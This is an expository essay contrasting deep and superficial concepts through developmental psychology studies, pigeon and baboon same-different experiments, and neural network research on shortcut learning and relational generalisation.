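# Superficial and deep concepts: when statistical summaries imitate human concepts

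## What makes a concept deep or superficial

A deep concept does not depend on particular perceptual features for its application, so it survives a change in appearance and supports inference. A superficial concept sorts things by a statistical summary of their perceptual features. Psychologists tell children a story that illustrates the difference. Some doctors take a raccoon, shave off part of its fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of foul-smelling liquid inside its body. The animal now looks and smells like a skunk. Five-year-olds tend to say it is a skunk, or cannot decide. Older children and many adults still call it a raccoon despite its appearance.

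The same question arises for a neural network, a computer program that learns from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Suppose such a program labels ten thousand photographs of raccoons and skunks without a mistake. It may have used a summary of fur colour and texture. If so, it mimics the concept of a raccoon, because it gives the answers a person would give on familiar cases. To share the concept, it would also have to apply it as people do in new cases and in reasoning. Testing it on ordinary photographs cannot show whether it would, because sorting them by fur gives the same answers as sorting them by the human concept.

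The pair "deep" and "superficial" has no single standard source, and several fields make the distinction in their own terms. The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler separates conceptual categories from perceptual ones, the writer Sarah Constantin separates concepts from percepts, and the machine-learning researchers Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio write of surface statistical regularities in pictures. In *Observational concepts*, a philosophical account of how perception contributes to thought, Weiskopf uses "observational" for concepts that perception alone can bring to mind, and contrasts them with concepts that go beyond what anyone can perceive. He treats observational concepts as a starting point from which a person who first tracks a category by its look later learns to think about it in ways that do not depend on the look.

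Uncles have no common look. Weiskopf, discussing an argument by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, imagines arranging for all the uncles in a room, and nobody else, to raise a hand. Anyone could then pick out the uncles at a glance, but only while the hands stayed up. In that room a raised hand is a surface statistic, a quantity computed from the input that correlates with a category in the data at hand. It doesn't define the category, because being an uncle means having a niece or nephew.

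### Judgements that go against appearance

The psychologist Frank Keil published his studies with the raccoon story and similar stories in 1989. Some were about natural kinds, such as animals, plants and minerals, and others were about artefacts. In one artefact story, the doctors saw off the handle and spout of a coffeepot, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, demonstrates the procedure with sixteen stories, eight of each sort. The child sees pictures of the thing before and after the operation and says what it is now. An answer scores 1 if the child thinks the thing has changed its kind, 2 if the child cannot decide, and 3 if the child thinks its kind is the same.

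Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated Keil's experiment with fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults, and added a question about what kind of babies the altered animal would have. She also estimated Keil's averages from his graphs.

| Group | Keil: living things | Keil: artefacts | Asplin: familiar natural kinds | Artefacts, same study | Offspring question, same study |
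|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 1.75 | 1.4 | – | – | – |
| Second grade / age 7 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Fourth grade / age 10 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Adults | – | – | 1.78 | 1.00 | 2.27 |

In both experiments, older participants distinguished the raccoon from the coffeepot more than younger ones did. But the scores differed so much that Asplin's adults scored about the same as Keil's kindergartners. Interview style may explain much of this difference. Keil's interviewers talked freely with the children, challenged their answers with questions that began "even though", and often told them what parents and babies the animal had. Asplin's assistant did not know the hypotheses and read from a fixed script. Asplin suspects that Keil's method made the children think harder and may also have led them towards the expected answer.

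Her question about babies drew higher scores at every age. Eight of the forty-five participants, four of them adults, said consistently that the animal had become the new kind and would bear young of the old kind. So the raccoon result is real, but less clear-cut than the textbook version. Many adults answer the bare question "what is it now?" by appearance, and use what they know about ancestry only when a question requires it. Participants' reasons also changed with age. Of the seven-year-olds' 210 justifications, 168 cited appearance and one cited biology. Of the adults' 220, 119 cited appearance and 46 cited biology. Psychologists still use the method, and *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) applies it to foods.

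Inference tasks can also pit category membership against appearance. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed four-year-olds a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish". She then explained that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin pops above the surface, and asked how the shark breathes. The study used twenty such sets of pictures. Adults rated the similarity of the look-alike pairs at 5.49 on a seven-point scale, against 2.46 for the pairs that shared a category, so appearance strongly favored the wrong answer.

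The children answered by category 68% of the time. They could not have known the facts beforehand, because a comparison group who saw only the third picture got 53% right, about chance. Another group reached 88% when label and looks agreed. Twenty undergraduates, who were asked harder questions about subjects like the arteries of a bird's heart, went by category 86% of the time. The children varied a good deal, with 37% going consistently by category and none consistently by looks.

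In follow-up studies, children still answered by category 63% of the time when synonyms or related terms, such as "bunny" and "rabbit", replaced the repeated word. The figure was 57% when they only had to choose a coloured dot to put on the picture, a choice unrelated to kind. That was not reliably above chance, but it was also not far below 63%. When the facts concerned properties that follow from size or shape, such as weight, the figure dropped to 49%, although four of the twenty children in that study still went by category throughout. Four-year-olds, then, have begun to sort out which properties go with a kind, but some also use category to infer properties that don't depend on it.

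A sceptic can object that a child who hears two animals called "fish" may treat the shared word as just one more resemblance, alongside fins and colour, without believing that the animals share anything hidden. *When Looks Are Everything* gives this objection some support. Children of four and five learned invented animal-like categories in which appearance conflicted with membership. They used membership to sort the animals but ignored it when inferring new properties. *Inductive Reasoning Revisited* starts from a neural network model of children's reasoning, which predicts that children will favour labels over appearance only when a category's members vary greatly in appearance. However, invented animals are a weak substitute for fish and rabbits, and children may reasonably expect membership in an invented category to be less informative.

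*Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989) gave the best-known explanation of why people trust a thing's kind over its appearance, which is that they act as if things have an underlying nature that makes them what they are. Ahn, Kalish and colleagues explain that these essential properties determine whether something belongs to the category and also produce its surface features. The essence is a placeholder, so a child can be sure that something inside a raccoon makes it a raccoon without knowing what, and most adults know little more. People don't assume that a coffeepot has a hidden nature of this sort, which is why sawing off its spout can make it no longer a coffeepot.

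A concept can be deep in this way and still be wrong, because depth describes how the concept works in someone's thinking, not whether it is accurate. People essentialise species, but the members of a species do not all share some inner property that fixes what they are. Species are distinguished by which populations interbreed. People also essentialise races, although variation within races is as great as variation between them.

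### Categories as graded similarity

Much human sorting works quite differently. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory in the 1970s from a remark of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the things covered by one word often share only a family resemblance. On this theory something falls under a concept when it has enough of the properties that members typically have. In a common version some properties count for more than others. Let xᵢ be 1 if the thing has property i and 0 if it does not, and let the weight wᵢ be how much that property counts. The thing belongs to the category if

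w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

where t is a threshold. A penguin loses the points for flying and still collects enough to be a bird. The theory explains why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit, findings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) reviews. Exemplar theory, a close relative, has people compare a new item with remembered members of the category instead of a summary. If the properties in the sum are perceptual ones, either theory describes a superficial concept.

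The altered raccoon is a problem for prototype theory because nearly all its visible features count towards "skunk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory does best with quick, unreflective judgements, and that people who stop to think go beyond similarity. Asplin describes a 1983 experiment in which Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman asked people to rate how good an example of an odd number various numbers were, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). The number 3 averaged 1.6 and 447 averaged 3.7. Fruit gave a similar spread, with cherry at 1.7 and coconut at 4.8. Yet every participant said it made no sense to speak of the degree to which 447 is odd, while 57% said it did make sense to speak of the degree to which a coconut is a fruit. People evidently have both a rule that settles which numbers are odd and a sense of which odd numbers are typical. Graded responses are therefore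 poor evidence that someone's concept is superficial.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes how some psychologists, partly in reaction to prototype theory, came to see concepts as resembling the terms of a scientific theory, tied together by causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives flu as an example. A person knows that flu goes with a virus and a runny nose, and also that the virus causes the runny nose. By its account, the dispute has more or less settled into the view that prototypes, remembered examples and small theories all play a part in how people categorise, even for a single subject. Human concepts are therefore not all deep. The same person may recognise a raccoon by its outline and also reason about its ancestry.

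### Conceptual depth in Copycat

Copycat, an artificial intelligence program described in *The Copycat project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995), represents a concept's depth as a number. The program solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl, replacing the last letter with its successor. A harder version asks about mrrjjj, and most people answer mrrkkk. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) gives a better answer, mrrjjjj. The groups m, rr and jjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, which increase one step at a time as the letters in abc do, so the matching change is to lengthen the last group. Although abc and mrrjjj have no letters in common, they share succession, an abstract relation, meaning one that can hold between things of any appearance.

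Copycat stores its concepts in a network of nodes and gives each concept a fixed value called its conceptual depth. *Metacat* (Marshall, 1999), a dissertation that extends the program, defines this value as an estimate of how abstract the concept is. The letter *a*, which the program can read directly from a string, is shallow, and *opposite* is deep. A concept becomes active when the program finds an instance of it, then gradually fades. Deep concepts fade more slowly than shallow ones, so an abstract idea continues to guide the search after the letters that prompted it are no longer active.

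Copycat's programmers set its depth values, and the program does not learn new concepts. It also does not have to recognize letters by sight, because its letters have no shapes, only names and places in the alphabet. Mitchell reprints a page of capital A's in typefaces so different that no single feature, such as a crossbar or a pointed top, reliably identifies the letter. Recognizing such letters is the sort of task for which engineers use neural networks.

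### How a neural network learns a category

A neural network receives an image as a long list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network consists of simple units that each multiply the numbers they receive by weights, add up the results, and pass on a number that depends on the total, for instance the total itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in prototype theory, except that there may be millions of units and no one chooses the weights by hand. The units form layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last gives a score to every possible label, such as "raccoon" or "skunk".

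At the start, the weights are random and the scores are useless. During training, the network receives a picture whose correct label is known. A procedure compares the scores with that label, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then repeats this with the next picture. After enough repetitions, errors become rare. Nothing in the procedure refers to ancestry or even to fur, so the network can use any feature that lowers the error. If all the skunk photographs come from night-time cameras, it can learn to identify skunks by the darkness of the picture. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it succeeds on the training and test data but is not the rule the designers wanted to teach.

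A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. In a layer of 500 units, it is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in a 500-dimensional space. Training shifts these points until the last layer can separate the raccoons from the skunks. "Representation" means less here than it does in cognitive science. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and can combine with others in deliberate thought. A pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture is dark does not meet either condition just because the dark pictures contain skunks.

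"Deep" in "deep learning" refers only to the number of layers. A hundred-layer network counts as deep even if it has learned only to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Asplin argues, following the psychologist Gary Marcus, that training from examples may not teach a network to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. Four of her stories concerned unfamiliar living things, such as the hoatzin, a tropical bird that doctors in the story made to look like a goose. People treated these cases like the familiar ones, so those who expected an altered raccoon to have raccoon babies also expected the altered hoatzin to have hoatzin babies. They could apply the general rule that the young of any species Y are Ys. A network with one output unit for each kind of baby would have trouble with the hoatzin, because "hoatzin baby" was the wrong answer in all of its thousands of training examples and its weights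 have come to suppress that answer. The argument counts against networks built this way, but it does not rule out networks in general, because a designer can let a network assemble its answers from smaller pieces instead of picking them from a fixed list.

### Three tests

Researchers can base tests on the altered raccoon, the hoatzin and the shark, and adapt each test for animals, infants or machines.

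One test of a concept's depth is whether a sorter keeps a thing in the same category after its appearance changes. The researcher changes how the thing looks but not what it is, as the doctors did in Keil's experiments. A sorter that relies on a surface statistic will change its answer when the statistic changes. People must still be able to categorize the altered thing, because otherwise a failure shows only that the picture no longer contains the necessary information.

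One test of a concept's depth is whether it transfers, meaning that it can be used correctly on material unlike the training material. People do this when they extend what they know about animals to a bird they have never heard of. Judging what counts as unlike is hard, because a network may have trained on millions of pictures, including one nearly identical to a picture the experimenter thinks is new. Researchers call a change between the training data and the data a system meets later a distribution shift. A shortcut can still work after a mild shift. If a network recognizes skunks by the dark background of photographs taken at night, testing it on new night photographs of skunks would not reveal the shortcut.

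A deep concept supports inference and explanation. Someone who knows that a shark is a fish can infer how it breathes, but also knows not to infer its weight from the weight of a tropical fish. Knowing which properties not to extend across a category matters as much as being able to extend the others, and the four children who extended even weight by category could only do the latter. Explanation requires more than inference because it depends on knowing which features cause which.

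A subject can pass one of these tests and fail another. The children in *When Looks Are Everything* sorted by category membership but drew inferences from appearance, and some of Asplin's adults judged that a raccoon had become a skunk but would still have raccoon babies. Any result for a machine also needs to be compared with a human result on the same items. Without that comparison, a program that averaged 1.78 on the stories about familiar animals and plants would seem thoroughly superficial, even though the adults scored the same.

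## Same and different, learned by pigeons and by neural networks

Two pictures can be the same, and so can two smells or two ideas. These pairs share no particular appearance, so a subject that could recognize sameness in any material would have a deep concept. Psychologists have looked for this ability in pigeons since the 1970s, and computer scientists in image-classifying networks since the 2010s. Both pigeons and networks have passed tests that seemed to require the concept, then failed others that a person would find no harder.

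### Sixteen icons at a time

In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe a 1997 experiment in which four pigeons learned to sort arrays of small computer icons. The researchers randomly split 32 easily distinguishable Macintosh icons into two sets of 16. A Same array showed one icon 16 times, and a Different array showed all 16 icons of a set once each. On each trial, the icons appeared in new random positions in a five-by-five grid. Half the birds had to peck a green button for Same and a red one for Different, and the other half did the reverse. A correct peck brought food. After a wrong peck, the trial repeated until the bird got it right.

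After 4,800 trials the pigeons averaged 93% correct. They then averaged 79% on arrays made from the 16 icons they had not trained on, where guessing would give 50%, so they had not simply memorized the training icons. In 1983 Wright and colleagues had trained pigeons and monkeys on pairs of slides. The monkeys went on to judge new pairs almost perfectly and the pigeons did badly, which suggested that monkeys might be able to learn the concept and pigeons might not. The results with arrays of 16 icons instead of pairs suggested that pigeons could learn it too.

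The drop from 93% to 79% may partly reflect how few icons the birds trained on. *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons* (2009) reports that pigeons that started with 64 or 1,024 items did as well on new items as on familiar ones. At matching set sizes, they also transferred as well as rhesus and capuchin monkeys. Pigeons that started with eight items did worse on new items, even after the experimenters enlarged the set.

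A grid filled with copies of one icon also has a regular texture, which a bird might learn to recognize. Young and Wasserman (2001), in *Evidence for a conceptual account of same-different discrimination learning in the pigeon*, tested this by shifting every icon a little at random. The shifts gave Same and Different arrays nearly the same balance of coarse and fine detail, but the birds' accuracy did not change. Rotating the icons made no difference either. *Avian Visual Cognition*, an online book, describes pigeons that learned the task even when the 16 icons appeared one after another, so there was no texture to see and the birds had to rely on memory.

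The pigeons' responses to mixed arrays were the first sign that they were not sorting as people do. Although every mixed array contained icons that differed, the pigeons chose "different" more often as the arrays went from two icons with eight copies each, through four icons with four copies, to eight icons with two. In another experiment, every mixed array contained exactly four kinds of icon. The birds still chose "different" more often when the four kinds were equally common than when one icon appeared 13 times and the others once each.

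### Entropy

Young and Wasserman concluded that the birds were responding to the variety of the array, which they measured by its entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

The sum runs over the kinds of icon in the array, and pₐ is the share of the array that kind *a* makes up. H is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the kind of an icon picked at random from the array. No questions are needed if all the icons are alike, and four are enough if 16 kinds are equally common, because each question can halve the possibilities. A kind with share p adds p × log₂(1/p) to the total, which gives the following values.

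| Array | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 13 alike, 3 odd ones | 13/16 × 0.30 + 3 × (1/16 × 4) | 0.99 |
| 12 alike, 4 odd ones | 12/16 × 0.415 + 4 × (1/16 × 4) | 1.31 |
| 8 icons, 2 copies of each | 8 × (1/8 × 3) | 3 |
| 16 different icons | 16 × (1/16 × 4) | 4 |
| 2 identical icons | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 2 different icons | 2 × (1/2 × 1) | 1 |

Suppose a pigeon has learned to respond "same" to arrays with an entropy of 0 bits and "different" to arrays with 4 bits, and classifies a new array by whichever value is closer. Two different icons have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bird should call them "same". *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* reports that pigeons consistently did. They had no trouble with small arrays of identical icons, whose entropy is 0 however many there are, but they called more of the Different arrays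 "same" as those arrays shrank. Pigeons also had difficulty telling 16 identical icons from a mixture of 13 identical icons and three odd ones, which has almost the same entropy as two different icons.

R² is the share of the variation in a set of results that a predictor accounts for. Across three experiments, each with four birds, entropy had an R² of 0.85 on the arrays the birds had not trained on. R² was 0.70 for the number of kinds of icon, 0.63 for the average number of copies per kind, 0.60 for the number of copies of the most common icon, and 0.05 for the number of copies of the least common icon. The mistake about pairs also fits a simple count of kinds, because two kinds is closer to one than to 16. Better evidence against the count comes from the experiment that held it at four, where the birds' answers still changed with the mixture.

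Pigeons do not always rely on entropy, though. Cook and colleagues gave pigeons arrays of several hundred elements, either uniform or with a patch of a second element. The birds learned to tell the two kinds apart with little difficulty, although they differed in entropy by somewhat less than 1 bit, and pigeons had had great trouble with pairs of icons, where the difference was 1 bit. Young and Wasserman accept that Cook's birds may have learned to look for something odd. In their own experiments, the arrangement of the icons also had a small effect, which they could explain by supposing that a pigeon attends to about six neighbouring icons out of the 16.

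### Baboons and people on the same arrays

Baboons behave much like pigeons on this task. In *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, Wasserman, Fagot and Young trained six baboons on the 16-icon arrays. The baboons transferred what they had learned to new icons, and their responses to mixtures depended on the degree of variety.

In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young gave two baboons a harder task called relational matching. The animal sees a sample array and must choose, from two other arrays, the one whose pictures are related in the same way, though it shares no pictures with the sample. Both baboons learned to do this with 16 pictures in the sample. When the experimenters cut the sample to two, the baboons did as well as before if the two pictures were identical but fell to chance if they were different. The change hardly affected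 two people who did the same task.

Most people also sort the mixed arrays differently from pigeons. When Young and Wasserman trained people as they had trained the birds, 80% called an array "same" only if all its icons matched and called any mixture "different", however slight. The other 20% gave graded answers. The researchers then trained people only on mixtures, for instance arrays with 1 bit of entropy against arrays with 3 bits, so that checking whether all the icons matched no longer helped. People's answers then followed entropy closely. When the number of icons varied, however, about half the participants, but none of the pigeons, seemed to judge an array's variety relative to the maximum possible for that number of icons, so that two different icons counted as just as varied as 16 different ones.

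Humans are also unreliable at learning by trial and error. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017), in *Children’s representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained adults on pairs of icons, and 52% of the adults failed to learn the task within 48 trials. None of those who learned it sorted later arrays by graded entropy. Hochmann and colleagues also doubt that the 20% with graded answers were doing what pigeons do. Pigeons' "different" responses rise steeply at low entropy and then level off, but most graded human answers follow another curve. That curve would fit people who had learned what "all the same" and "all different" look like and were guessing which of the two a mixture resembled more.

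### Whether variety is a substitute for sameness

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that an animal can use entropy to pass the test without having the concept. It can reduce the array to a single estimate of its variety, then press one button for low variety and the other for high. Once it has that estimate, the icons and the relations between them no longer matter. An animal can also pass relational matching this way, by choosing a low-variety array whenever the sample has low variety. Penn and colleagues conclude that neither task could show that an animal understands sameness as a relation, however well it performed. To show that, the animal would have to apply the concept beyond the cue it trained on and use it in further inferences.

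Their evidence includes a study by Bovet and Vauclair of baboons that had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and had also learned to sort objects into food and not food. The baboons then had to treat two objects as the same if both were food or both were not. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials to reach 80% correct on new pairs. If they had a single idea of sameness that covered both looks and edibility, it helped them very little. However, they must have used some of those trials to find out that edibility now mattered instead of looks, which an experimenter could simply have told a person.

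In *Mechanisms of same–different conceptualization*, Wasserman, Young and Castro (2021) draw the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. They argue that entropy is the basis of the same–different concept, since pigeons, baboons and human adults all use it to tell same from different. On this view, the all-or-nothing rule that most people adopt would be a refinement of an ability they share with pigeons.

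The arithmetic gives this view some support. An array has zero entropy exactly when all its items are the same, so a subject that set its cut-off just above zero would agree with people about arrays of any size. The pigeons set their cut-off too high, but the quantity they use does define the category, whereas a raised hand has no such connection with being an uncle. Entropy is therefore an unusually good surface statistic, and any argument that the pigeons' concept is superficial has to depend on what they can do with that concept.

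Computing entropy also involves matching, because the visual system must register that one icon is of the same kind as another. Hochmann and colleagues regard such matching as a low-level perceptual process that does not amount to a representation of sameness. In their example, an animal sees a square and must then choose another square over a triangle. It can remember the square and pick whatever matches, and it can do the same with any other shape. The animal needs no mental symbol for sameness, just as people recognize a friend without thinking about the relation of identity.

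Thompson and Flemming, in a commentary published with *Darwin's mistake*, describe monkeys that seem to have gone beyond judging variety. The monkeys learned to sort arrays of six identical or six different items, and did just as well when the number fell to two. If they were still judging variety, one would expect them to have particular difficulty with different pairs, but they did not. Thompson and Flemming suggest that variety helps an animal get started and that a categorical judgement can then take over. The same monkeys failed relational matching over thousands of trials, which is puzzling if that task requires only an estimate of variety.

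Penn and colleagues replied that two identical items still have an entropy of 0 and two different ones an entropy of 1, so an animal with fine enough discrimination could still rely on variety. Matching might demand finer discrimination than these monkeys had. This is possible, but it also means that no level of success with pairs could count against the entropy explanation. Wasserman complained in his commentary that they had dismissed every existing test without describing one they would accept. Penn and colleagues answered with an appendix of proposed experiments, including tests of analogy and of transitive inference.

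Later work on pigeons has added detail without settling this question. O'Donoghue, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *It's not all the same to pigeons*, trained birds to choose between a pair of identical items and a pair of different ones, with a cue that showed which pair to choose. On some trials they replaced one of the pairs with a familiar but ambiguous picture. Whether the cue called for "same" or "different", the birds reliably rejected the wrong pair but did not reliably choose the right one. Earlier tests had suggested that pigeons might represent only sameness, but these birds evidently kept track of difference as well. They could still have done so by rejecting low-variety pairs when the cue called for "different" and high-variety pairs when it called for "same".

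Shimada, Ohkita and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulties in the learning of same-different discrimination using multiple-item displays in pigeons*, had trouble teaching pigeons to judge whether anything had changed between two displays of several items, shown one after the other. The variety of items within a display doesn't help in this task, because the bird has to compare one display with the other. Pigeons that depended on variety would be expected to struggle, but the task also demands more memory and attention, both of which Shimada and colleagues consider important to how the concept forms.

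### Children between variety and sameness

Children may respond to variety first and learn the relation later. Hochmann and colleagues gave preschool children the matching task with arrays of 16 items and with pairs. Three-year-olds succeeded with 16 items but failed with two, because they succeeded only when they could use entropy. Some four-year-olds followed the all-or-nothing rule that most adults use, and these children tended to explain their choices with the words "same" and "different". Children did not succeed robustly with pairs until age six. Hochmann and colleagues suggest that learning what the words mean helps children use the relation, but their results could also mean that grasping the relation helps children use the words.

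Walker and Gopnik (2017), in *More than meets the eye*, report that even toddlers understand sameness. They showed 80 children aged about 18 to 30 months a box that played music when the experimenter put certain blocks on it. For half the children, pairs of identical blocks set off the music and pairs of different blocks did not. For the other half, the blocks in each pair were glued together, so the pair looked as it did before but was now a single object. Each child then chose between a new identical pair and a new different pair, glued or separate as before. The identical pair was the choice of 73% of children who saw separate blocks but only 40% of those who saw glued blocks, and the 40% was not reliably different from chance.

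Walker and Gopnik argue that a child who relied on how varied the blocks looked would have done equally well in both groups. That rules out variety in the picture as a whole, but not variety among objects. A glued block is one object, and the entropy of a single object is 0 whether or not its halves match. A toddler who measured variety among objects would also succeed with separate blocks, but could not use that measure to tell matching glued blocks from mismatched ones. It is also odd that two-year-olds succeed with pairs when three-year-olds fail. The tasks differ, since the toddlers were finding out how a toy works, and earlier studies by Walker and colleagues found that success even on the toy task declines in the preschool years.

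### The same test for networks

Most experiments on networks use pairs, the case that pigeons find hardest. The pairs usually come from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 puzzles that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. In its first puzzle, a picture contains two abstract shapes in random positions, and the network must determine whether they are the same. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

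Researchers began with convolutional networks, for years the standard kind for classifying images. Their layers contain small filters, grids of weights that pass over the whole picture and respond wherever a certain pattern appears. Such filters suit categories with a typical appearance. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, call these perceptual concepts and contrast them with relational concepts, which apply only to two or more things. A filter can respond to stripes or a pointed ear, but no single pattern appears in all pairs of matching shapes.

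A network can nevertheless represent sameness in principle, and a very small one is enough if someone has already turned the two items into lists of numbers. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) shows this for a network with one layer between input and output. One way to build such a network is to use two units for each position i in the lists a and b. One unit computes aᵢ − bᵢ and the other bᵢ − aᵢ, and each passes on its result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Together they give |aᵢ − bᵢ|, and adding up all the positions gives

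D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

D is zero when the lists are identical and positive when they differ anywhere, so the network can answer "same" whenever D is below a small threshold. This rule works even for lists the network was not trained on, but it is still a cut-off on a measure of difference, the kind of procedure that Penn and colleagues regard as a substitute for the concept. Training may not find suitable weights, even though they exist. Pictures are harder still, because the network must first locate the two shapes and encode them so that it can compare them regardless of position.

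In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre found that convolutional networks of various depths and filter sizes had difficulty with same-different puzzles. Others then got larger networks to succeed on the original shapes, and in 2022 Puebla and Bowers tested whether these networks could transfer what they had learned to nine new versions of the puzzle with other kinds of shapes. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) recounts that networks trained on the original shapes usually gave correct answers for regular and irregular polygons, which look similar to those shapes, but wrong ones for lines and arrows, which do not. Two large networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, performed at chance on lines, although they had previously trained on more than a million photographs. *MindSet* (2024) points out that people can judge whether any patterns they can see are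 the same or different.

This failure resembles the pigeons' failure with pairs, but the cause is probably different. The pigeons handled unfamiliar icons fairly well but failed when the number of icons changed. The networks always saw two items and failed when the shapes changed, so they had learned something more closely tied to appearance than entropy is.

A different kind of network did much better. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared several network designs, kinds of earlier training and sets of shapes. Some of the networks were transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use an operation called attention to let the encoding of each patch draw on the encodings of the others. Certain transformers that were trained first on large collections of images and then on the same-different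 task judged unfamiliar material with nearly perfect accuracy. Transfer was best when the same-different training used abstract shapes without colour or texture, which left fewer shortcuts and little for the network to use except the shapes' outlines.

Lepori and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Tartaglini's, examined the inside of such transformers in 2024 and often found two stages. The earlier layers encoded the features of each object separately, and the later layers compared the objects. A fault in either stage could prevent a network from transferring to new material. Finding a comparison stage is better evidence than accuracy alone, because comparing two encoded objects uses the relation between them, while a network could be accurate just by learning how matching pairs of polygons tend to look. This evidence does not meet the full standard that Penn and colleagues set for animals,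 since the network only has to label pictures, not use sameness in a further inference.

Stabinger and colleagues predicted in 2020 that attention would be important for relational concepts, and the success of transformers seemed to confirm this. But Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, got good results from small convolutional networks without attention or earlier training on photographs. They used the original puzzle and the nine versions by Puebla and Bowers. With ordinary training on all ten, networks with two, four or six convolutional layers averaged almost exactly 50%, even on new pictures of the kinds of shapes they had trained on. A few results were exceptions, such as 99% for the two-layer network on scrambled shapes.

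Gupta and colleagues then kept the networks and the pictures and changed only the training method, to one called meta-learning. Let Lₜ be the network's error on shape type t. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights φ that makes the sum of the errors Lₜ(φ) small. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that make the sum of

Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

small. The expression in brackets is the set of weights the network has after one small training step, of size α, on shape type t. The network practises on four to ten labelled pictures of one type, adjusts its weights, and receives a score on three further pictures of that type. The procedure then changes the starting weights so that the scores after practice improve across all the types. A starting point that suits only polygons would leave the network too far from a solution for arrows, so the method rewards whatever the types have in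 common.

The six-layer network now answered almost perfectly on all ten types. To test transfer, Gupta and colleagues left one type out of training, tested the network on it, and repeated this for each of the ten. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven types and lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, which had also been the hardest for the ResNets. The network did worst on lines, but was still consistently above chance. The earlier failures therefore came at least partly from how people had trained convolutional networks, and do not prove that such networks cannot learn the relation.

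The comparison with people is still not quite even. The method gives the network a few labelled examples of the new shapes before testing it, whereas a person who already knows what "same" means needs none. Lines were also harder for the network than polygons, which should not have happened if it had learned a rule that didn't depend on how the shapes look.

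## How infants and small networks learn cats and dogs

The pigeons learned to tell same from different for food rewards, and the networks learned it from labelled pictures. A three-month-old looking at photographs of cats gets neither food nor labels, but after a dozen photographs the baby treats a new cat as familiar and a dog as new. An older child knows much more, including that a cat is an animal, that it has kittens, and that dyeing its fur won't make it a skunk.

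Psychologists disagree about how a child gets from a summary of how cats look to a concept of cats. Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas think that the summary is the beginning of the concept, and that the child gradually enriches it with facts about cats. Jean Mandler thinks that concepts come from a second process that works alongside perception from early in life. Susan Carey agrees with Mandler that perceptual and conceptual categories differ in kind, but doubts that an infant could get from one to the other without some innate ideas.

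### Twelve photographs and a test

Infants tend to look longer at unfamiliar things. In 1993 Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz used this tendency to study infants of three to four months. Each infant saw twelve photographs from one category, two at a time, and then a new cat beside a new dog. Infants who had seen cats looked longer at the dog, but infants who had seen dogs showed no preference. The first group seemed to have formed a category of cats that excluded dogs, and the second a category of dogs that included cats. The infants had no prior preference for dogs, and they could tell individual cats and individual dogs apart. Both groups also looked longer at a bird.

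Dogs vary more in appearance than cats, which might explain the asymmetry. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, tested this idea with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The input was ten measurements of the animal in a photograph, including leg length, ear separation and nose width. The network had to pass these through a middle layer of eight units and then reconstruct all ten. This requires using regularities among the animals it trains on, so it reconstructs animals similar to those well and different ones badly. Mareschal and colleagues treated the network's error as the counterpart of looking time, reasoning that a baby keeps looking at something until an internal representation of it fits.

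Researchers measured the photographs from the 1993 study and trained networks on the measurements of twelve cats or twelve dogs. After learning cats to a fixed standard, the networks had an average error of 0.26 on a new cat and 0.45 on a new dog. After learning dogs, they had an average error of 0.35 on a new dog and 0.41 on a new cat. The gap was much smaller after training on dogs, as it was for the infants.

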